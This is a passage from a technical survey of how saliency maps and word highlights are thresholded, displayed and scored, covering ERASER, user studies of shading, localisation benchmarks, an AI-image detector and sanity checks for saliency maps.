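Working backwards from the full input helps when units matter only in combination, because a search that started from nothing and added one unit at a time could overlook them. Removing any single unit from one of the resulting sets brings the score below τ, but a different, smaller set may also reach τ. The first step takes 1,225 runs of the classifier for 49 units and about 500 billion for a million, so the method is practical only for inputs with fairly few units.

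Calling a set sufficient makes a claim about the model's score, which anyone can test by hiding the rest of the image and running the model. A heatmap cut at 20% of its maximum implies no particular score, but researchers can still test it the same way. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, ran this test on 50,000 ImageNet photographs with a VGG network. They divided each photograph into a grid of 49 patches and called a region sufficient if it kept at least 90% of the network's original confidence. Their search started from the highest-scoring patches of an attribution map and added patches one at a time, keeping the most promising combinations. It found a sufficient region of at most 10 patches for about 80% of the photographs. Regions of that size taken from Grad-CAM or I-GOS heatmaps were sufficient for only about 50%.

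The result of the test depends on how researchers hide the rest of the image. When Shitole and colleagues used blur instead of black, smaller regions were enough to pass. They suspect that black patches create artificial edges, which lower the network's confidence. A caption for such a mask should therefore give both τ and the kind of fill.

### Several regions that each suffice

A single cut-out, even a correct one, can suggest that the model depends on that region alone. Suppose the dog's head is sufficient for the answer "dog" but not necessary, because the leash and front legs together are also sufficient. A search for the smallest region would show only the head. A developer might then expect the model to fail when something covers the head, and would not learn that the leash can contribute to the answer.

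Carter and colleagues' method would find both sets in this example because it keeps searching after the first. But the sets it finds cannot share any units, so it would miss a second set that also included the head.

Shitole and colleagues found three different regions in a photograph of a goldfinch that were each enough for a confident, correct answer. It is unclear how common this is, because their figures conflict. They report an average of 1.87 sufficient regions per photograph when regions may not overlap, and 4.51 when any two may share one patch. But in their breakdown by photograph, 79% have only one non-overlapping region and about 18% have two or more, which implies an average of about 1.2. Even by this breakdown, a single mask leaves out at least one other sufficient region for almost one photograph in five.

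A structured attention graph shows several regions at once. Its top level has up to three sufficient regions, chosen to overlap as little as possible. Each region branches down into copies with one patch removed, then copies with another removed, each labelled with the classifier's confidence. A branch ends when the confidence falls below 40%. Readers can see which regions are sufficient and which patches are essential to each.

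In the user study, 60 engineering students each answered ten questions. Each question showed two versions of a photograph with different parts hidden, and the student had to predict which one the classifier would give the original label with more confidence. Students answered first without an explanation and then with one.

| Explanation | Correct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Structured attention graph | 8.6 |
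| I-GOS heatmap | 5.4 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 5.3 |

Guessing would give 5. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a later summary of the group's work, reports 57% accuracy without an explanation, so the heatmaps did not help and may have done slight harm. The paper suggests that the heatmaps led people to focus on a single explanation. Students with heatmaps were also about equally confident in their right and wrong answers. Those with graphs were less confident when they were wrong, though the graphs took longer to read.

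However, the task suited the graphs. The questions were about partly hidden photographs, which are also what a graph consists of, each labelled with the classifier's confidence. The exact versions in the questions never appeared in the graph, but students could click on an answer to highlight the parts of the graph that overlapped with it. The heatmaps had no comparable feature. According to the later summary, the study also used photographs with multiple explanations, for which a single heatmap is weakest.

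Shitole and colleagues tested two reduced versions with 40 more students. Students who couldn't click did worse than those with the full graph but still significantly better than those with either heatmap. Students who could click but saw only the sufficient regions, without the copies below them, also did worse. To get the full benefit, readers therefore need to see both several cut-outs and what happens when a region loses a part.

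### Recognising the object in a masked photograph

Two user studies from 2026 also showed people masked photographs, but asked what was in the picture instead of what the model would do. *MorphoSHAP* attributes predictions to shapes found in the image. In its study, the method's own masks revealed only the most important shape, and the other methods' masks revealed the same number of pixels. Participants chose from four possible objects or answered "Not sure".

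Participants answered correctly 91.7% of the time with Grad-CAM's masks and 89.7% with MorphoSHAP's, a difference of about five answers. Two other methods scored 85.6% and 81.6%. The paper describes MorphoSHAP as the fastest to read, but the differences in time were not significant. When participants later compared heatmaps from all the methods, they chose MorphoSHAP's in 60.1% of trials and Grad-CAM's in 15.2%, although the two had been about equally useful for recognising the object.

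In Zhang and colleagues' study of facial expressions, masked photographs did better than bare heatmaps, but line sketches were better still at conveying details such as a raised eyebrow, except at the shortest viewing time. In separate interviews, one person used a masked photograph to confirm a judgement they had already made: "I should be correct since I see the curvy mouth highlighted by the AI".

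Masks score well on tasks like these when they reveal the most recognisable part of an object, whether or not the model used it. A faithful cut-out for the husky classifier would show a patch of snow, so anyone asked to name the animal from it would have to answer "Not sure".

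## Highlighted words in text

Highlighting a text usually hides less than cutting out part of a photograph, because readers can still see the unmarked words. They can also form their own opinion about which words matter, which can influence how they interpret the highlights.

Attribution methods for text score each token, which is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) lists the main ways to get these scores. Most of them, such as gradients and LIME, are also used for images.

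Two common ways to show the scores are shading and rationales. Shading gives each word a background colour that gets stronger as its score rises, which makes a heatmap of the text. A rationale is a selected set of words or sentences, all marked the same way. It is like a binary mask, except that the rest of the text usually stays visible.

Suppose a model labels the review "The food was cold but the staff were wonderful" as positive. "Wonderful" scores 0.50, "cold" −0.20, "but" 0.12, and the other words less than 0.10 each. Shading in two colours shows one strong word in favour of the label and a weaker one against it. A rationale of the two highest-scoring words marks "wonderful" and "but". If the software ranks words by absolute value, it marks "wonderful" and "cold" instead, and the reader cannot tell that "cold" counted against the label.

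### Choosing which words to mark

The simplest rule marks the k highest-scoring words, but the right k depends on the length of the text. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) collects seven datasets whose average text lengths range from 16 to 4,761 tokens. Marking ten tokens would cover more than half of a typical text in the dataset with the shortest texts and about 0.2% in the one with the longest. Marking a fixed share, such as 10%, avoids this problem, but like a percentile rule for images, it marks the same share however much the scores differ.

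A third option is to train a model to select words. DeYoung and colleagues describe a 2016 design by Lei and colleagues that uses two networks. The first takes the whole text as input and produces a binary mask that selects words, and the second predicts the label from those words alone. The networks are trained together and need only the correct labels, although human rationales can be added to the training data.

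Such rationales are faithful to the second network, which receives no other text, and DeYoung and colleagues therefore consider them inherently faithful. But the first network receives the full text, and the rationale doesn't show why it selected those words. In principle, it could recognise a negative review from the full text and pass on a single word that signals its conclusion.

### How ERASER scores each form

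ERASER is a benchmark for comparing explanations of text models. In each of its datasets, people have marked the words or sentences that support the correct answer. The benchmark measures how well an explanation agrees with these human rationales and, separately, how faithful it is to the model.

Two measures compare a model's rationale with the text people marked. The first compares passages, and counts a match if the model's passage and a human-marked one have a token-level intersection over union (IoU) above 0.5. The second compares individual tokens. Both produce an F1 score, which is high only if the model marks most of what people marked and little else.

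The passage and token scores can differ. If a person marked "not very good" and the model marked only "good", the IoU is one third, which is too low to count as a passage match, but the one correct word still counts toward the token score. With Lei and colleagues' design on film reviews, training with human rationales raised the passage score from 0.012 to 0.124 and lowered the token score from 0.322 to 0.285.

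For graded scores, ERASER tries every possible threshold. At each one, it calculates precision (the share of selected tokens that people marked) and recall (the share of human-marked tokens that were selected). It then reports the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC).

Faithfulness also has two measures. Let m(x) be the probability the model gives its predicted label for the text x, and let r be the rationale:

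- comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)
- sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

If the probability is 0.90 for the whole text, 0.30 without the rationale and 0.85 for the rationale alone, comprehensiveness is 0.60 (0.90 − 0.30) and sufficiency is 0.05 (0.90 − 0.85). A good rationale has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency.

Both measures need a definite set of words, so graded scores must first be converted into one with a cutoff. DeYoung and colleagues describe two ways to do this. One keeps as many top-scoring tokens as the dataset's average human rationale contains. The other keeps the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and averages the results, so the outcome depends less on any single threshold. The table gives results for film reviews using the second method. Attention is a set of weights that the network uses to combine information from different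 words.

| Source of the scores | Agreement with people (AUPRC) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention's word rankings match people's highlights best here, but removing the words that LIME ranks highest changes the prediction more. On ERASER's fact-checking dataset, however, LIME did best on all three measures, including how well it matched people's highlights.

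All these measures for graded scores depend only on how the scores rank the words. If the top word scores 0.90 and the next 0.10, the results are the same as if they scored 0.90 and 0.89. ERASER therefore doesn't test the differences in strength that shading adds to a ranking.

### What makes a shaded word seem important

Shading is useful only if readers judge a word's importance by its colour. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested whether they do. In the main study, 50 people recruited online each saw 150 short English sentences from reviews. They learned that a model had judged whether each review was positive or negative, and that stronger red meant a more important word. They rated, from 1 to 7, how important one randomly chosen word in each sentence had been to the model.

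The researchers coloured the words using random scores, not a model's output. Each participant saw different scores, so long words and emotional words were no more likely to be dark than any others. If people still rated long words differently at the same shade, the difference had to come from the readers. The researchers then used a statistical model to separate the influence of each factor across about 7,400 ratings.

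The researchers repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking model. A third study, with 60 new participants, used English reviews again, but with real scores from Integrated Gradients. The table shows which factors other than the score itself significantly affected the ratings.

| Factor | English, random scores | German, random scores | English, real scores |
|---|---|---|---|
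| Word length | yes | yes | yes |
| Sentence length | yes | yes | no |
| How many sentences the person had already seen | yes | yes | no |
| Rank of the word's shade within its sentence | yes | no | yes |
| How positive or negative the word is | yes | not tested | no |
| How common the word is | no | no | yes |
| Position in the sentence | no | yes | no |
| Capital letters | no | yes | no |
| Grammatical role | no | yes | no |

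Word length was the only irrelevant factor that affected ratings in all three studies. In the first, ratings rose with length up to about eight characters and then fell. In German, where words are longer, ratings levelled off at around 15 characters. Ratings rose because longer words have larger coloured boxes, but Schuff and colleagues could not fully explain the fall.

Other effects suggest that people compare shades with each other instead of with a fixed scale. A word seemed less important if its neighbours were darker, even when its own colour stayed the same. Words in longer sentences also got lower ratings, perhaps because a longer sentence is more likely to contain a very dark word.

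Participants' own opinions also affected their ratings. They rated strongly positive and strongly negative words higher, as if they were partly judging how they would have classified the review. One participant gave a full stop only a 3, "even though the AI coded it as red color", because they didn't see why punctuation should matter.

The comments also show that some readers applied their own threshold. They described very lightly shaded words as having no colour and gave them the lowest rating, although the scores contained no such division. People see bands in a rainbow colour scale in a similar way, but here the effect occurred with a single colour.

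These effects are fairly small. In the first study, the shade moved ratings by roughly ten units on the statistical model's internal scale, while word length moved them by less than one. Most readers will therefore recognise the most important word in a shaded sentence if it clearly stands out. The distortion matters more when two words have similar scores, because a difference in length could then change which one seems more important. The factors that mattered in only one study are less certain, because testing many factors at once makes chance findings more likely.

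### Corrected colours and bars

The third study also tested two ways of reducing these distortions. Each participant saw 50 sentences with ordinary shading, 50 with corrected shading and 50 with bars.

The corrected shading used the statistical model from the first study to predict which words people would overrate or underrate. Software then made the overrated words lighter and the underrated ones darker, in many small steps. The bar version left the text uncoloured and showed each word's score as a bar in a separate area. All bars had the same width, and the top and bottom of the area marked the highest and lowest possible scores.

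The bars almost completely removed the effect of word length, but the corrected shading replaced it with a different distortion that Schuff and colleagues describe as equally strong. They credit the correction with removing the drift in ratings over time, because ratings stayed level with corrected shading. But this study found no significant drift with ordinary shading either, so the correction had little drift to remove.

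Neither the bars nor the corrected shading fixed most of the other problems. The researchers had expected bars to stop people from judging words relative to their neighbours, since each bar has a visible minimum and maximum, but the effect remained. Corrected shading also means that the colours no longer match the scores. Two words with equal attributions can have different shades, which would mislead a developer who wants to compare exact values.

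The participants in these studies did not see rationales. Marking all selected words in one colour would remove differences in shade, but a long word would still have a larger coloured area than a short one.

### Shading ten words or marking them equally

*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) compared binary and continuous highlighting. Participants read hotel reviews and decided whether each was genuine or written to deceive. A simple classifier was right on 87% of the reviews, while people without help were right on 51.1%, about the same as guessing.

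Lai and Tan showed one group the classifier's ten most heavily weighted words in each review, all highlighted in the same colour. Another group saw the same ten words in shades of blue, with darker shades for larger weights. Each group had 80 people, and each person judged 20 reviews. Both kinds of highlighting improved accuracy slightly. Lai and Tan had expected shading to work better, but the difference between the two was not significant (p = 0.335).

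This is weak evidence that gradation doesn't matter in text. Both groups saw only ten coloured words, so the experiment compared two ways of colouring a selection and didn't test shading the whole review. The colours also didn't show whether a word pointed to a genuine or a deceptive review, because that would have revealed the classifier's answer. Knowing that one word has twice the weight of another is of little use if you don't know which answer either supports. One participant relied instead on a training example, a deceptive review in which they had noticed many instances of "my" and "I".

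Adding the classifier's answer raised accuracy much more, to 61.9% with the answer alone and 72.5% with the answer and shaded words. Lai and Tan did not test the answer with single-colour highlights, so we don't know whether the shading caused the further improvement.

When the researchers highlighted random words, people followed the classifier's answer 73.4% of the time, significantly more often than with no highlights. They followed it 78.7% of the time when the highlighted words came from the real explanation. Some of the increase therefore came from the mere presence of highlights, which may make readers trust a prediction more even if the words have nothing to do with it.

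Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, found a similar risk with highlights that a language model writes itself. Their method prompts the model to tag facts in the question and the parts of its answer that rely on them, so the tags are generated text rather than attributions. With the highlights, people with limited time recognised correct answers faster and more accurately but were also more likely to accept wrong ones.

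In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2024) tested several ways of showing how likely each part of a language model's answer is to be true. Participants liked the version that coloured every phrase by its score best. Some had rated the model as accurate despite several errors, and they trusted it less once they saw the errors marked in colour.

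These colours show factuality scores, not attributions. The scores estimate whether a phrase is true, and a false phrase can still strongly influence a model's output. The researchers also wrote the answers and scores by hand, so the displays were more reliable than real ones would be. The main result is a preference, so it has the same weakness as the ophthalmologists' ratings of retinal images. Still, a preference for colouring everything makes sense in this task, because someone checking facts needs to know about every phrase, including those that are probably true.

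### Marking words or whole sentences

Two rationales can mark the same amount of text but look very different. In a 200-word review, a 10% rule could mark 20 scattered words or one 20-word sentence. In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) tested how this choice affects readers.

Participants judged whether IMDB film reviews were positive or negative, and whether Wikipedia articles were neutral or promotional in tone. One group saw plain text, another saw single words highlighted, and a third saw whole sentences highlighted. In both highlighted versions, software marked the parts with the highest attributions until it had covered 10% of the text. The times are averages for the whole survey.

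| Display | Film reviews: correct | Film reviews: time | Wikipedia: correct | Wikipedia: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 87% | 35 min | 62% | 38 min |
| Single words | 80% | 35 min | 61% | 52 min |
| Whole sentences | 84% | 35 min | 65% | 34 min |

Both single-word and sentence highlights lowered participants' accuracy on film reviews. The overall difference between the three groups was significant (p = 0.001), mostly because of the single-word highlights. The three-point drop with sentence highlights could be due to chance. The classifier was nearly always right on these datasets, so a poor model can't explain the lower accuracy.

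Zafar and colleagues suggest that the task was too easy for highlights to help. That explains why accuracy didn't rise, but not why it fell. Perhaps participants read the highlighted words and skimmed the rest, though the study didn't measure what they read. A film review often praises the actors before dismissing the film, so a few highlighted adjectives can mislead a reader who skips the sentences around them.

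People were more accurate with highlighted sentences than with highlighted single words on both datasets, but neither difference was significant by the researchers' own test. The paper describes the gain on Wikipedia articles as significant, although the test across the three groups gave p = 0.19. The clearest result for Wikipedia was that people shown scattered highlighted words took about 14 minutes longer than people shown no highlights and were no more accurate.

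Sentence scores can also be more stable than word scores. Zafar and colleagues trained the same classifier twice on the film reviews, from different random starting values, and compared the top-scoring quarter of each text. The two selections were identical in 53% of cases for sentences and in none for single words. This is partly because a review has far fewer sentences than words, which makes an exact match easier. On Wikipedia articles, however, the single-word selections overlapped more than the sentence selections.

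Marking a whole sentence also hides which part of it mattered. If only "superb" affected the model's output, the reader still sees the whole sentence in colour and may assume the model understood all of it. The study had no version with graded shading, so it can't show whether keeping the faint scores visible would have prevented the loss of accuracy.

### What readers assume about the unmarked words

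An unmarked word, like a hidden part of an image, may have had no influence or may have scored just below the threshold. It may also have counted against the label or repeated evidence that another word already provided.

Even when people write rationales, the meaning of unmarked text depends on the instructions they are given. DeYoung and colleagues distinguish sufficient rationales, which contain enough evidence for the answer, from comprehensive ones, which contain all of it. Unmarked text may therefore include more evidence if the rationale is sufficient, but should not if it is comprehensive. Both kinds look the same on the page, so readers need a caption to know which kind they are seeing.

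In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested how well people recognise what cannot be inferred from an explanation. Their 200 participants saw explanations of models that predict the risk of a disease from seven health measurements. For each explanation, they judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge the first statement but none about the second, so the correct answer to the second was always "cannot infer".

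One explanation was a bar chart of how much the model relied on each measurement overall. It didn't show whether a higher value raises or lowers the risk, but many people thought it did. On average, 68% were right about what the chart showed, but fewer than 39% recognised what it left out. People who drew a conclusion the chart didn't support were more confident than those who realised they couldn't draw one.

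Another explanation was closer to a binary mask. It plotted how the prediction changes with two of the measurements while the others stay fixed. The researchers picked the two at random from those the model used, but participants tended to assume these were the most important. People understood this plot better than any other explanation, with 85% right about what it showed, but were still poor at recognising its limits.

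The low scores may partly reflect the format of the test. "Cannot infer" was the right answer to four of the eight questions, but people chose it fewer than twice on average, and some may have felt that a survey question ought to have a definite answer. That wouldn't explain why they recognised the limits of some explanations better than others. The study used tables of health data, not text, so it doesn't show how often readers misjudge unmarked words. But if people assume that two randomly chosen measurements matter most because they are shown, they could easily assume that unmarked words don't matter.

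More elaborate charts don't necessarily help. *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* (Collaris, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared three charts of the same attributions for predicted house prices, in two experiments with 546 participants in total. A bar chart shows each attribution separately. A waterfall plot places the bars end to end, from the average price to the predicted one, and a force plot packs the bars that raise or lower the price into a single row. People understood bar charts and waterfall plots about equally well. They did worse with force plots in the first experiment, though the gap was less clear after a redesign. When asked what would happen if one feature increased, 91% expected the price to rise or fall, although none of the charts showed this.

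## How display choices change the verdict on attribution methods

Researchers often compare attribution methods by scoring their maps automatically, for example by how well each map overlaps a reference mask. Applying a threshold or changing the scale can alter these scores as well as a reader's impression. A method can therefore rise or fall in a ranking even if its maps are no more or less faithful than before.

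### The same map with and without its faint parts

Online marketplaces approve refunds partly based on customers' photographs, which image generators have made easy to fake. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) built a detector for AI-generated review photographs and looked for an attribution map that a moderator could show alongside the detector's verdict.

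The detector passes each photograph through a large pretrained vision network and adds 44 hand-designed measurements of fine pixel patterns. A small network then turns these outputs into a probability that the photograph is AI-generated. The dataset contained 186,527 photographs, about 9% of them generated. The first detector scored 0.9999 out of 1 on held-out photographs, but it did so mostly by recognising file formats. The real photographs were WebP files and the generated ones were JPEGs. When the researchers re-saved the generated test photographs as WebP, the score fell to 0.7254. A faithful map of that detector would have explained how it told file formats apart. The researchers therefore trained the final detector on images whose last round of compression was the same.

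The test set for scoring the maps contains 368 photographs that AI tools had edited in one place, each with a mask of the region the tool was told to change. The median edit covers 8.4% of the photograph. The masks are imperfect references. One of the three editing tools typically made about a third of its changes outside the mask. The detector is also mainly meant to catch fully generated photographs, and it flagged only 142 of the 368 edited ones. A map that misses the mask may therefore still accurately show what the detector relied on.

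The map they chose combines three others. The first blurs one superpixel at a time and records how far the detector's score falls. The second looks for a small region whose removal has most of the possible effect, and the third marks patches that look unlike the rest of the photograph. In the version meant for viewers, the software hides the lowest-scoring 80% of the combined map. The researchers measured its overlap with the masks in two ways:

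- Pixel average precision (pixel AP) applies the precision-recall measure from ERASER, the text benchmark, to pixels. It averages the precision over all thresholds, weighting each step by how much recall it adds, so it too depends only on the order of the scores.
- Relevance mass is the positive attribution inside the mask divided by all the positive attribution in the map.

| Version of the map | Pixel AP | Relevance mass |
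|---|---|---|
| All scores | 0.486 | 0.278 |
| Lowest 80% hidden | 0.434 | 0.476 |

Hiding the faint parts made the map worse by one score and much better by the other. The dog from the first section shows why average precision can fall. Its object mask covers the head, front legs and body, which rank first, third and fourth among the ten regions. As the threshold drops to include each of them, precision is 1, 2/3 and 3/4, so the average precision is 0.81. Hiding the lowest 80% leaves only the head and the leash. The other eight regions tie at zero, so any threshold that includes one of them includes them all, and precision is 3/10 for both the front legs and the body. The average precision falls to (1 + 0.3 + 0.3)/3, or 0.53.

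Relevance mass starts at 0.59, because the three regions hold 0.59 of a total attribution of 1. The cut raises it to 0.67, because the head holds 0.40 of the remaining 0.60. In general, let T be the total positive attribution and I the part inside the mask, and let t and i be the amounts that the cut removes from each. The cut changes relevance mass from I/T to (I − i)/(T − t). Relevance mass rises whenever i/t < I/T, which means that the mask contains a smaller share of the faint attribution that the cut removes than of the total.

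Pixel AP usually falls because the ties remove any order the faint pixels had. It would rise only if that order was worse than no order, for example if the map ranked the faint edited pixels behind nearly all of the background.

The two relevance masses also limit coverage. The cut cannot add attribution inside the mask, so a map with these average values would have a coverage of at most 0.278/0.476, or 58%. A moderator would see a cleaner map that is missing at least 42% of its positive attribution.

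Relevance mass favors maps that highlight one place, which may suit a moderator, while pixel AP favors maps that keep the faint parts in a useful order, which may matter more to a developer. Either score can be used to compare methods only if every map has the same threshold. Kuturin and colleagues ran their main benchmark without a threshold, and occlusion had the highest relevance mass, at 0.287, compared with 0.226 for their combined map. If they had thresholded only the combined map, it would probably have had the highest relevance mass by a wide margin.

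### A blob in the middle of the picture

The benchmark used 200 of the edited photographs and included two maps that do not depend on the detector. One is a soft blob in the centre of every image, and the other marks the edges in the photograph. The benchmark also included a causal test, which blurs regions in order of their scores and measures the average fall in the detector's output. The last column shows how much larger this fall was than the fall for a random map.

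| Map | Pixel AP | Relevance mass | Highest point inside the mask | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined map | 0.466 | 0.226 | 44% | +0.155 |
| Centre blob | 0.462 | 0.216 | 56% | +0.037 (not significant) |
| Edge map | 0.380 | 0.252 | 65% | +0.015 (not significant) |
| Occlusion | 0.256 | 0.287 | 60.5% | +0.176 |
| Random map | 0.170 | 0.168 | 7.5% | 0 |

The blob scores about as well as the combined map on pixel AP and far better than occlusion, but occlusion does far better than the blob on the causal test. The blob does well on overlap because many edits lie near the middle of the picture, and a very large edit almost has to include the middle. On 58 small edits, the combined map had a pixel AP of 0.336 and the blob 0.290. On the eight largest, the blob had 0.925 and the combined map 0.743.

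The detector flagged only 75 of the 200 photographs, so the result also depends on how researchers count the ones it missed. Giving every missed photograph a score of zero lowers the combined map's pixel AP from 0.466 to 0.200 and the blob's from 0.462 to 0.175. RISE, which covers the photograph with random masks, had the best result in the causal test, at +0.177. But its maps contained positive attribution for only five photographs, so its pixel AP of 0.459 is almost meaningless.

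The placement of the map also affected the scores. The detector receives only a central square of each photograph, but the scoring code at first stretched each map over the whole photograph. In that version, which used an earlier detector, the combined map scored 0.398 and the blob 0.497. With the maps in the right place, the combined map scored 0.489 and the blob 0.491, so the combined map went from clearly behind to nearly level without any change in its attributions.

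The causal test has limits too, because its ranking of attribution methods may hold for only one detector and one way of hiding regions. All the results in the table come from hiding regions with blur, and occlusion also uses blur to make its map, which may give it an advantage. With the earlier detector, switching from blur to the average colour moved the combined map from below the random map to above it, although neither difference was statistically clear. That detector classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and no map beat the random one on them. With the final detector, 12 of 17 maps did.

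### Benchmarks with a fixed threshold

Localisation researchers had run into similar problems years earlier. Many localisation methods build on class activation mapping (CAM), a forerunner of Grad-CAM. CAM tends to give high scores only to the most distinctive part of an object, such as a duck's face, so later methods tried to spread the scores over the whole object. Published accuracy on a set of bird photographs rose from 49.4% to 62.3%.

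Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, found that much of the reported progress over CAM was illusory. Many studies drew a box around the pixels that scored above a fixed fraction of the maximum, usually 20%. A sharply peaked map has fewer pixels above that threshold than a spread-out one, so it gets a smaller box. When Choe and colleagues gave each method its own best threshold and the same amount of labelled data for tuning, the best of the five newer methods beat CAM by only 0.2 percentage points on average. The original studies had also differed in their training settings and in how much labelled data they used, so the threshold was only one cause of the earlier gains.

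The dog's scores show how strongly a fixed threshold can affect the result. Squaring every score makes the map more peaked and taking the square root makes it flatter, but neither changes the order of the regions.

| Dog's scores | Regions above 20% of the maximum | IoU | Relevance mass | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Squared | 2 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
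| Square root | 8 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.81 |

Squaring cuts the IoU to a third and raises the relevance mass. Only average precision stays the same, because it depends solely on the order.

Choe and colleagues recommend pixel AP for datasets with masks. Their version pools the pixels of all the test images before ranking them, so it still depends on how researchers normalise each map. For datasets that have only boxes, they propose MaxBoxAcc, which counts the images whose box has an IoU of at least 0.5 at each threshold and reports the best result. This treats peaked and spread-out maps equally, but it uses the test annotations to choose the threshold, so its score is a best case.

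MaxBoxAcc still depends on a second threshold, the required IoU. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) points out that a box with an IoU of 49.9% counts as a miss, just like one with 1%. On the bird photographs, a reported MaxBoxAcc of 98.45% made the task look solved, although the IoU was only 73.12%. A later version of MaxBoxAcc, by Choe and colleagues, averages the results for required IoUs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

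For some maps, no threshold can keep the whole object and remove everything else. Choe and colleagues give the example of water, which may be a better clue to a duck than its feet, because photographs of ducks show water more often than feet. A map that reflects this scores the water above the feet, so any threshold that keeps the feet also keeps the water. The dog has the same problem, since the leash ranks above the front legs.

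### A threshold fitted to each scan

MaxBoxAcc uses one threshold for a whole dataset. In the brain-tumour study from the first section, Nguezet and colleagues chose a threshold for each scan by comparing the possible masks with the tumour's outline. The best percentile ranged from 71 to 96. Their scans measure 225 by 225 pixels, so before clean-up the mask kept about 14,700 pixels at the 71st percentile and about 2,000 at the 96th.

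A clinic would have to fix the percentile in advance because it has no outline for a new patient. At the 85th percentile, every mask would contain about 7,600 pixels, roughly half as many as the best threshold keeps in the first case and almost four times as many as it keeps in the second.

Fitting the threshold also makes the comparison between methods less useful. Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, reached a mean IoU of 0.259, against 0.157 for Grad-CAM and 0.155 for ScoreCAM. Grad-CAM++ might also do best at a threshold chosen beforehand, but the study doesn't test this.

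If the aim is only to outline the tumour, the network may already offer a better way than the attribution map. Nguezet and colleagues trained it with a second output that predicts the outline directly, without being given one for each new scan. But this outline would not explain why the network chose a particular diagnosis, which is the purpose of the attribution map.

### Maps from networks with random weights

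A different way to check a map needs no mask. If a map reflects what a network has learned, then destroying what the network has learned should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into two tests:

- In the first, they replaced the network's trained weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back layer by layer, and made a new map after each step.
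- In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backprop is a variant of the gradient method that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network. Its maps barely changed even when all the weights were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no trained model.

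For Integrated Gradients, the result depended on whether the maps kept their signs. With absolute values, the shape of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network, and the pixels' ranking by attribution stayed similar. When the maps kept their signs, the rank correlation between the original and new maps fell to about zero (no relationship between the rankings) almost as soon as the researchers randomised the top layers.

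This happens because Integrated Gradients multiplies a pixel's difference from the baseline by the average gradient, and randomising the weights changes only the gradient. With a black baseline, a black pixel gets an attribution of zero from any network, while a bright pixel tends to get a large one, which may be positive or negative. Taking the absolute value removes the sign, which depends on the network, and leaves much of the image's brightness pattern, whatever the weights are.

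Researchers had already disagreed about the signs. An earlier workshop paper by Adebayo and colleagues, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), reported that trained and random networks produce similar explanations. In *A Note about* (2018), Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, replied that the analysis was to blame for this result. They re-examined the maps for images of handwritten digits, in which nearly 80% of the pixels are black.

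The black pixels in the digit images get zero in both maps, and shared zeros push the rank correlation towards 1. In a simulation with two unrelated maps, sharing zeros at half of the positions raised it above 0.8. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation between the digit maps dropped to about 0.4. They got almost the same value by multiplying one image by two different sets of random numbers, so the shared image can account for all the remaining similarity. Keeping the signs reduced the correlation to zero.

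They also pointed out that scaling every map to the full range of brightness hides a change in the sum of the attributions. Integrated Gradients attributions add up to the difference between the network's output for the image and for the baseline. As the weights became random, this sum approached zero, but the scaled maps looked as bright as before.

Sundararajan and Taly argue only that the workshop paper had not shown Integrated Gradients to be untrustworthy. In their later paper, Adebayo and colleagues addressed these objections by reporting results with and without signs. They still concluded that an analyst could mistake a map from a network trained on shuffled labels for a legitimate one. The two sides largely agree that the signs in the maps change while the outlines remain. Neither side tested whether people shown the maps would notice the difference.

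*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that the results of these tests depend on the images. It used images containing two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Guided Backprop highlighted whichever object the network was trained to name, and its maps looked clearly different from those of a random network, so it passed this version of the test. Plain gradients also passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the outcome also depends on how researchers randomise the weights, although Adebayo and colleagues had got the same results with two kinds of random numbers.

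Passing the test shows only that the maps change when the weights do, and a map of fresh random noise would also change every time. Even so, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which proposes a new image classifier, concludes from the test that the regions its maps highlight are "indeed what the model sees".

A map can also be informative even if it stays the same when part of the model is randomised. Kuturin and colleagues' detector has a small network on top of a pretrained vision network, and they trained only the small one. Attention rollout computes its maps using only the vision network's attention weights, so randomising the small network could not change them. Yet blurring the regions highlighted in these maps lowered the detector's score significantly more than blurring random regions did. Perhaps the vision network's attention is already concentrated on parts of the photograph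 that matter to any classifier built on it.

### From better scores to better understanding

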